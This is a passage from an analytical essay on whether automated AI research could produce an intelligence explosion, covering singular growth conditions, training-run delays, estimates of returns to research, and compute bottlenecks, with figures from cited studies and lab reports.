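If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) = A², for example, going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, going from 4 to 8 takes an eighth, and so on, for a total of 1. When f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite.

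Ord's example of growth between these two is

dA/dt = A × log A

The relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the rate rises slowly. The time for each doubling shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and because those fractions add up to infinity, A stays finite at every point in time. Under this rule, A always takes the same time to square itself. If it goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second, 100 million in the third and 10 million billion in the fourth.

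This rule could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from each other's work. Kurzweil preferred this rule to the ones that reach infinity, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord regards the range of such rules as narrow, and points out that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it.

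A rising growth rate therefore doesn't show that growth is singular. Ord's measure from earlier, which grows 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.32 and 1.72. If the pattern continues, it reaches about 310 after a year and passes a thousand in the fourteenth month, but it never becomes infinite.

Growth is hyperbolic if the monthly rate rises in proportion to the measure's own level instead of with the date. For example, a measure that starts at 1 and grows continuously, at a rate of 10 per cent a month when it stands at 1, 20 per cent when it stands at 2, and so on, reaches infinity after ten months. But it begins more slowly than Ord's measure. After five months it has only doubled, while Ord's has grown 3.6-fold, and it doesn't catch up until about five days before the ten months are over. Until then, anyone comparing their levels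 would think Ord's measure was the one exploding.

Ord points out that the blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out singular growth without a strong assumption about the form of the rule. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, but only for the range the estimate covers.

### Growth in rounds

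Differential equations also assume that each improvement feeds back immediately. Real AI systems have to design, train and start using a successor before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and including it changes the results considerably.

Suppose A starts at 1 and every round adds A² to it. After one round A is 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in the time of a single round. If a round lasts three months, A is therefore infinite after three months in the continuous model, but only 2 in the model with rounds. Growth in rounds is still extremely fast, with A passing a thousand within a year, but A can never reach infinity if the rounds have a fixed length.

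Ord proves that two conditions are necessary, and together sufficient, for growth in rounds to be singular:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Growth that fails one condition is not singular, however easily it meets the other. If round n lasts 1/n months, the total time is infinite, as in the earlier example with 12/n months, so growth is not singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, so growth is singular. But this second process adds only about 14 units to A in its first million rounds, so "singular" can describe growth that nobody would call an explosion.

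The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much the same threshold for computers that design their successors. The rounds shorten quickly enough for the whole series to end in a finite time if the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only n times as fast. In the n² case, if the first round takes 12 months, the next ones take 3 months, 1.3 months and three weeks, and the whole series ends before month 20.

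A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is super-exponential, but not whether it could be singular. In the example that goes 1, 2, 6, 42, the doubling time falls towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last, yet every round takes three months. The generation time is needed to tell whether growth could be singular, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report it.

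### Training runs and the shortest possible round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI range from decades for a new method of making chips, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a change to the scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps. The very short loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffolding without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

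Training is the obvious delay today, and it works like the fixed manufacturing time in the earlier chip example. Suppose efficiency doubles in each round, and the first round takes nine months of research and three months of training. AI does the research, so research time halves every round, but the training run always takes three months. The first five rounds last 12, 7.5, 5.3, 4.1 and 3.6 months. Efficiency would become infinite at month 18 if training took no time, but with the training runs it takes four years to grow a thousandfold, and growth settles at about 16-fold a year.

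Growth thus can't stay singular if rounds have a minimum length, and how much it slows depends on what each round adds. Growth ends up linear if every round adds the same amount, ends up exponential if every round adds the same percentage, and stays super-exponential if the percentage keeps rising. The minimum length also matters. If each round brings a doubling, a thousandfold increase takes two and a half years with three-month rounds but ten days with one-day rounds.

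Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, estimates how much training runs would slow an explosion that would otherwise happen. In its spreadsheet model, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except with very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasts more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one. Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would make progress accelerate more slowly but would not stop it from accelerating.

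The theoretical analysis behind that conclusion assumes that training runs get shorter as the explosion proceeds. One of the two main ways this could happen is that developers use more efficient training methods to finish sooner instead of building a more capable model. Forethought estimates that training efficiency has been doubling roughly every six months, and cutting a run from 100 days to one takes between six and seven doublings. Developers can't use the same doubling both to shorten a run and to improve the next model, so shortening runs this way reduces the gain per round.

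Alternatively, developers could skip the long training run and improve the existing model through fine-tuning (a short period of additional training), prompting or scaffolding. According to Forethought, a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in a particular area as much as using five times the computing power in training would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would. These gains are large, but they build on a given model, and Ord's doubts about very short loops apply to them too. Training runs could probably become much shorter than they are now, but they probably couldn't keep shrinking for ever.

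Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. While people do the research, growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall towards machine speeds, so the growth rate climbs and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, until it approaches a ceiling and levels off. This is only one possible path, since it assumes that every round brings the same percentage gain. But it shows that the super-exponential phase could be real and worth modelling without lasting very long.

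### Which assumptions make the growth rate rise

The table shows which assumptions about feedback support the two strongest growth claims, a rising growth rate and singular growth. It leaves out ceilings and tasks that AI can't do, either of which could stop growth early on any of these curves.

| Assumption about feedback | Does the growth rate keep rising? | Is growth singular? |
|---|---|---|
| Instant feedback, with r at or below 1 | No | No |
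| Instant feedback, with r above 1 at every level | Yes | Yes |
| Instant feedback, with growth at A log A | Yes | No |
| Steady percentage gains, in rounds that approach a shortest length | Noticeably only at first | No |
| Rising percentage gains, in rounds with a shortest length | Yes | No |
| Steady percentage gains, in rounds that shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite | Yes | Yes |

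The fourth row is the training example, in which a round takes at least three months. Once efficiency has grown 64-fold, a round takes less than 5 per cent longer than that minimum, so the growth rate hardly changes during the rest of the rise to a thousandfold. The thousandfold increase still happens, but the claim that the growth rate keeps rising through hundreds or thousands of times the starting level mostly fails.

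The fifth row shows that the growth rate can keep rising even if rounds have a minimum length. As AI researchers get faster, they could do more work before each training run instead of finishing the same amount sooner, and if r stays above 1, the percentage gain per round goes up. Singular growth is impossible with a minimum round length, whatever we assume about the gains. At most, a hyperbola could describe growth well while rounds are still getting shorter.

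For this reason, an r above 1 supports the claim of a rising growth rate much better than it supports singular growth. Even then, the growth is in A, which in the standard model is the efficiency of AI software. Claims about intelligence also depend on efficiency continuing to turn into intelligence at a rate that doesn't get much worse.

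## Estimating the returns to AI research

Fully automated AI research would keep speeding up if the returns to research, r, were above 1 and nothing else held it back, so several groups have tried to measure r. They compare how fast human research effort grew with how fast software improved, because they can't yet observe AI systems doing all the research.

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. If efficiency instead takes three years to double, r is two thirds. Nobody has good data on either growth rate, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

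### Ideas get harder to find

The case for low returns starts with evidence from ordinary industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found that research effort has risen substantially almost everywhere while research productivity has fallen sharply. For example, the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

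Thorstad gives two more examples of declining research productivity. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Better anglers face the same problem, so he expects the productivity of AI researchers to decline too, whatever advantages they have in intelligence or memory.

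*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which researchers working with METR had AI agents look for ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more quickly. Human labour for this task costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains more or less levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Thorstad's pond analogy predicts this pattern, although the agents' cost curve comes from a single run and later agents may be able to find harder improvements.

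But research productivity can fall a long way while r stays well above 1, as happened in semiconductors. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors, which puts r at about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high.

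Chip progress, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, has returns far above the threshold. It stayed exponential because doubling the transistors on a chip didn't double the number of chip designers. If it had, progress would have accelerated. In automated AI research, better software does add researchers, so defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept Bloom and colleagues' findings and reply that the workforce may grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

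The reply works only in fields where r is above 1, and many fields aren't like semiconductors. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and that Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. With returns that low, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only about a fifth to a quarter. We can't infer from other industries whether r is above 1 for AI software.

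### What the software record shows

The best data on software come from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, whose developers publish every proposed change and test whether it makes the program stronger. They measured research effort by the number of tests, and progress by how much extra computing time would have brought the same Elo gain as each update. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just over one standard error below 1, so it is only weak evidence against acceleration.

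Most other fields have no comparable record. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of efficiency growth per field, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. The central estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because the data are better. But chess is also the field that looks least like training a language model, and I don't see how to settle that trade-off without more data.

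Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. Using published papers as the measure of effort, they estimated r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of about 0.96. Measuring effort by one company's resources instead of by papers therefore halves the estimate for language models,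 taking it from above the threshold to below it.

Both measures leave out relevant research. A count of language papers omits ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes a lot to work in computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips omits the academics whose work OpenAI builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the big labs, so including it would slow the growth of measured effort and raise the estimate of r, though nobody knows by how much.

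The measure of progress matters at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, meaning how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same performance. The lowest covers only the first and longest phase of training, on small models, and the highest covers everything developers do. Suppose research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume:

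| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, encountered the same disagreement. His central estimate of the returns for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A software intelligence explosion, which in his simulations also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, occurs in 49 per cent of cases. That share rises from zero in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

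A more awkward problem is that all these records come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements, including the transformer behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small. Part of what looks like better software may therefore be an effect of bigger computers, and r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. The effect could be large in computer vision. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months. OpenAI tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which leaves out improvements that only help at larger scales. Using OpenAI's doubling time instead of Epoch AI's is enough to lower r for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8.

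### Adjusting the estimates by judgement

Forethought has tried to correct for these problems. In its first paper, from March 2025, it started from the results for computer vision and other software, raised them to account for improvements missing from the efficiency data, and reached a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, sets out the corrections one at a time.

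| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

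The paper gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would at first accelerate. It includes an unusually frank account of how much of this is guesswork.

The steps mostly multiply, so an error in any of them carries through to the end. The second step, the largest, doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that step, the result would be about 0.6. If we kept it but left out the correction for new scales of hardware, the result would be about 2.1. Each of these choices changes the result by more than the gap between the estimate of 1.2 and the threshold.

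The next table puts the main estimates together.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, from test records | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several software fields, adjusted by judgement | None | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
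| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.96 | None |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, from several sources | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Counting the rows above 1 would be misleading, because several of them reuse the same computer vision data and nearly all measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running a model. Ho and Whitfill add that if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, all their estimates might fall by a factor of three, which would put them all below 1. I think r for today's AI software could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

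### From r to a speed-up

In the standard model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(r−1)), where β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Change in the growth rate with each doubling | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain, compared with the start | Time to a thousandfold gain |
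|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 per cent slower | 0.55 times | 13 months |
| 1 | None | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 7 per cent faster | 2 times | 7.5 months |
| 1.89 | 36 per cent faster | 22 times | 3.6 months |

The first and third rows are on opposite sides of the r = 1 threshold, yet their times to a thousandfold gain differ by less than a factor of two. The difference is greater for larger gains. A millionfold gain would take about three years at r = 0.83 and 11 months at r = 1.2. For the first few years after automation, how long the first doubling takes may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

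Chan and colleagues used this kind of calculation to get their figure of a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half. They average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 (how much extra researchers help) and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth about 31 per cent faster, so after 8.5 doublings AI would make progress ten times as fast as today. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace with human researchers, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, for a total of about 17 months.

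The calculation assumes that AI has already automated all the research, that the amount of useful AI labour grows at the same rate as software quality, and that data and computing power never limit progress. It also assumes that r stays at about 1.4 while software quality improves more than 360-fold. The result is too cautious in one respect, because the calculation assumes that automation gives no immediate boost and research starts at the old human pace.

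I am more worried about λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists would expect less than double because people duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say that the data can't determine λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. But the timing depends on the difference between the two as well as the ratio. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17.

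Forethought's August paper also supports this point, although that was not its aim. Its central values are 0.25 for β and 1.2 for r, so each doubling makes growth only 3.5 per cent faster. Making growth ten times as fast would take 66 doublings, more than Forethought thinks software has room for. But Forethought also assumes that replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Research could therefore become much faster as soon as it is fully automated and hardly accelerate after that.

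### Is AI progress already sustaining itself?

AI systems now do a lot of AI research, so we might hope to see the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff, computing power or any other outside input. Faster progress alone doesn't meet this definition. If a coding tool made every researcher twice as productive and then never improved, research would speed up at once, then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to help research enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

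Their calibration, from September 2026, multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

1. **The returns to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1.
2. **How much capability a gain in efficiency brings.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a doubling of computing power has gone with about 4.5 extra points. They assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. In their units, this number is 6.5.
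3. **How much research effort rises with each extra point of capability.** They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they solve for the value that would be needed.

If r is 1, each point of capability must make research about 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep its speed without more staff or chips. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points of capability, which at that rate makes research about 1 per cent more productive. That is just enough to find the next 1 per cent gain at the same speed.

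Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed to meet the condition. Meeting it over the same period would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

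The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power, so research as a whole speeds up less than people's work does. Both considerations make it less likely that the loop is sustaining itself.

Two others point the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may be worth far more than the early ones. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be over 40 per cent.

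So the best reading of the calibration is "not yet", though this is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

### What the companies and evaluators report

Anthropic's figures from September 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, show the fastest change. The share of its research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. The figures measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about a third faster, though Claude also helps people with much of the remaining work.

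In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). Its internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Either the situation changed within weeks or people at the lab interpreted the evidence differently.

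Outside measurements show that progress is fast. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every seven months under the older trend. The best public models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by the time of the report. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

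Neither measurement shows where the speed comes from. Epoch AI put the trend in its index at about 14 points a year from September 2024. Training runs have used four to five times as much computing power each year since 2010, and in the calibration, algorithms improve threefold a year. Together these make a gain of 12- to 15-fold a year, or 16 to 18 points at 4.5 points per doubling. The growth in inputs that was already under way is therefore enough to account for the trend, without extra help from AIs doing research.

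That doesn't prove that AI is contributing nothing, since all these figures are rough and AI may have produced some of the algorithmic progress. A clean test would be to keep a lab's staff and chips fixed for a year and check whether successive improvements came faster or slower, but no lab is likely to agree to this while its competitors are expanding. Ho and Whitfill suggest smaller experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

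### How far the estimates reach

Every estimate of r comes from research that people led, on systems that were mostly well below human level. The expansion premise is about research by machines that have already passed the best humans and are on the way to AI++. To apply these estimates to the premise, we have to assume that returns stay similar across a range nobody has observed.

In computer vision, the record covers about 13 doublings of efficiency, one every nine months from 2012 to 2022, for a ten-thousandfold gain. But on the central estimate given earlier, a step in capability as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes a 500-fold efficiency gain. If that rate applied to computer vision, a ten-thousandfold gain would produce only about one and a half such steps. It is hard to believe that the distance from the cleverest human to AI++ is that short, however we measure it.

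The returns could also differ between intelligence and efficiency. Ho and Whitfill say that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world, but most models treat more copies as equivalent to better ones. Intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so r would be lower if we measured progress in intelligence. But a more intelligent researcher may find ideas that no number of less intelligent ones would, which would make r higher. Thorstad's fishing comparison leaves out the possibility that a new kind of angler might find a new pond. There is very little evidence on which effect is larger.

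The standard model also lacks a good record at such speeds. Economists built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth of several orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, when in practice they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

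An acceleration could also occur without leading to AI++. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the world. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. A feedback loop based on such tasks could sustain itself for a while and produce systems that are superb at optimising AI software but much less capable at everything else. With r above 1, the loop would meet the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the result would fall far short of a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

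An r slightly below 1 wouldn't refute the expansion premise either, since the premise allows the expansion to take decades. The premise depends more on how much each gain in efficiency increases intelligence and on how long the gains continue.

The estimates therefore make compressed progress a serious possibility but do little to meet Thorstad's demand for evidence that fast growth would last. As AI takes over more of the work, researchers could get better evidence by measuring r again for each generation of systems to see whether it is falling. That would require labs to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

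## Finding the bottlenecks

If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. For example, a job with nine days of coding and one day of waiting for an experiment would still take one day if the coding were instantaneous. If the coding were ten times as fast, the job would take 1.9 days, and further gains would come mainly from shortening the wait.

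An r above 1 makes research accelerate only if nothing else holds it back, so the next step is to look for bottlenecks. Thorstad uses the nine-tenths arithmetic from Aghion, Jones and Jones to argue that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth. In his summary, he goes further and claims that one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic only supports a slowdown.

A fixed bottleneck rules out singular growth but still allows very large gains. The growth rate can't keep rising for ever, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can no longer grow. Suppose β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, and automation makes research ten times as fast in a single jump, with no further speedup. By the time software efficiency has grown a hundredfold, progress is back to its old pace. But if efficiency was doubling every year before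 the jump, it still grows a thousandfold in under nine years, compared with about ten if it had kept doubling yearly.

Anthropic may already be running into a bottleneck. METR found that the company's overall progress in capabilities was twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026). Staff, however, informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive. METR spent three months inside the company, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

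If AI made part of the research twelve times as fast, left the rest unchanged and doubled the overall speed, that part was about 55 per cent of the work. Doing that part instantly would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2 times. O'Shei attributes the gap between the twelvefold and twofold speed-ups to shortages of computing power, electricity and clean data. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity, and the public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

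### Substitutes and complements

The nine-tenths arithmetic assumes that nothing can replace the slow tenth. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with coal and gas for a power company. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other, as with cars and petrol.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and a company responds by using 3 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 3. If σ is 0, the company keeps the same proportions at any price. When one of the inputs stays fixed, output has a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

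Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make AI software progress only about 30 times as fast. The table extends that example, holding computing power fixed and giving both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest speed-up from unlimited researchers |
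|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

So showing that researchers and computing power are complements isn't enough. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the shortage of chips prevents almost any speed-up, while at 0.9 it would hardly matter for the first few years. An estimate has to be quite precise to tell these cases apart.

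### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of the chips the company was probably using, and the computing power it used for research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so they could compare the change in relative price with the change in computing power per employee.

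The result was a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. But ideas for large models may need testing on large models, and the leading models grew enormously during those years. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces computing power with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company can run, calculated by dividing its research computing by its training computing. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

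The same data support opposite conclusions about whether computing can substitute for other inputs, because a unit of computing power became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the relevant price is that of a unit of computing power, they were switching to a cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes, but if it is that of a frontier-sized experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

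If σ is above 1, a fixed stock of chips doesn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, and the returns to research decide whether one happens. If σ is exactly 1, we have to multiply those returns by labour's share of research input. Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction comes from a labour share of one third. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

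Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of research and development computing and experiments used the rest. A constant ratio also implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the estimate for frontier experiments badly wrong.

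The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. Leaving out the years before 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating the price of computing differently lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Even a value of 0.89 would leave room for a speed-up of several hundred times.

Other evidence on whether small experiments are good enough is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. But Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data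 Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses two such breakthroughs: the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. AI researchers with small budgets might test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it.

We could learn more from an experiment than from these records. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill propose studies at different scales in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. To decide between the two estimates, a lab could give many teams of AI researchers the same problem, vary the number of researchers and the computing budget separately, and repeat the trial for target models of different sizes. If extra researchers can make up for a small budget at every size, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is closer to the truth. If the budget needed for a useful discovery grows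 in step with the target model, the estimate for frontier experiments is closer to the truth. The trial would be expensive because the lab would have to check that the discoveries still worked at frontier scale.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

A lack of chips could hold back a large AI workforce, and so could an inability to do some of the work. The standard model ignores the second possibility by assuming that more workers can make up for less ability. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, the model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

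Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run the AI researchers are both fixed.

Suppose only efficiency improves. AI becomes almost free on the tasks it can do, but people still have to do the rest, so total research effort can't exceed

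L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

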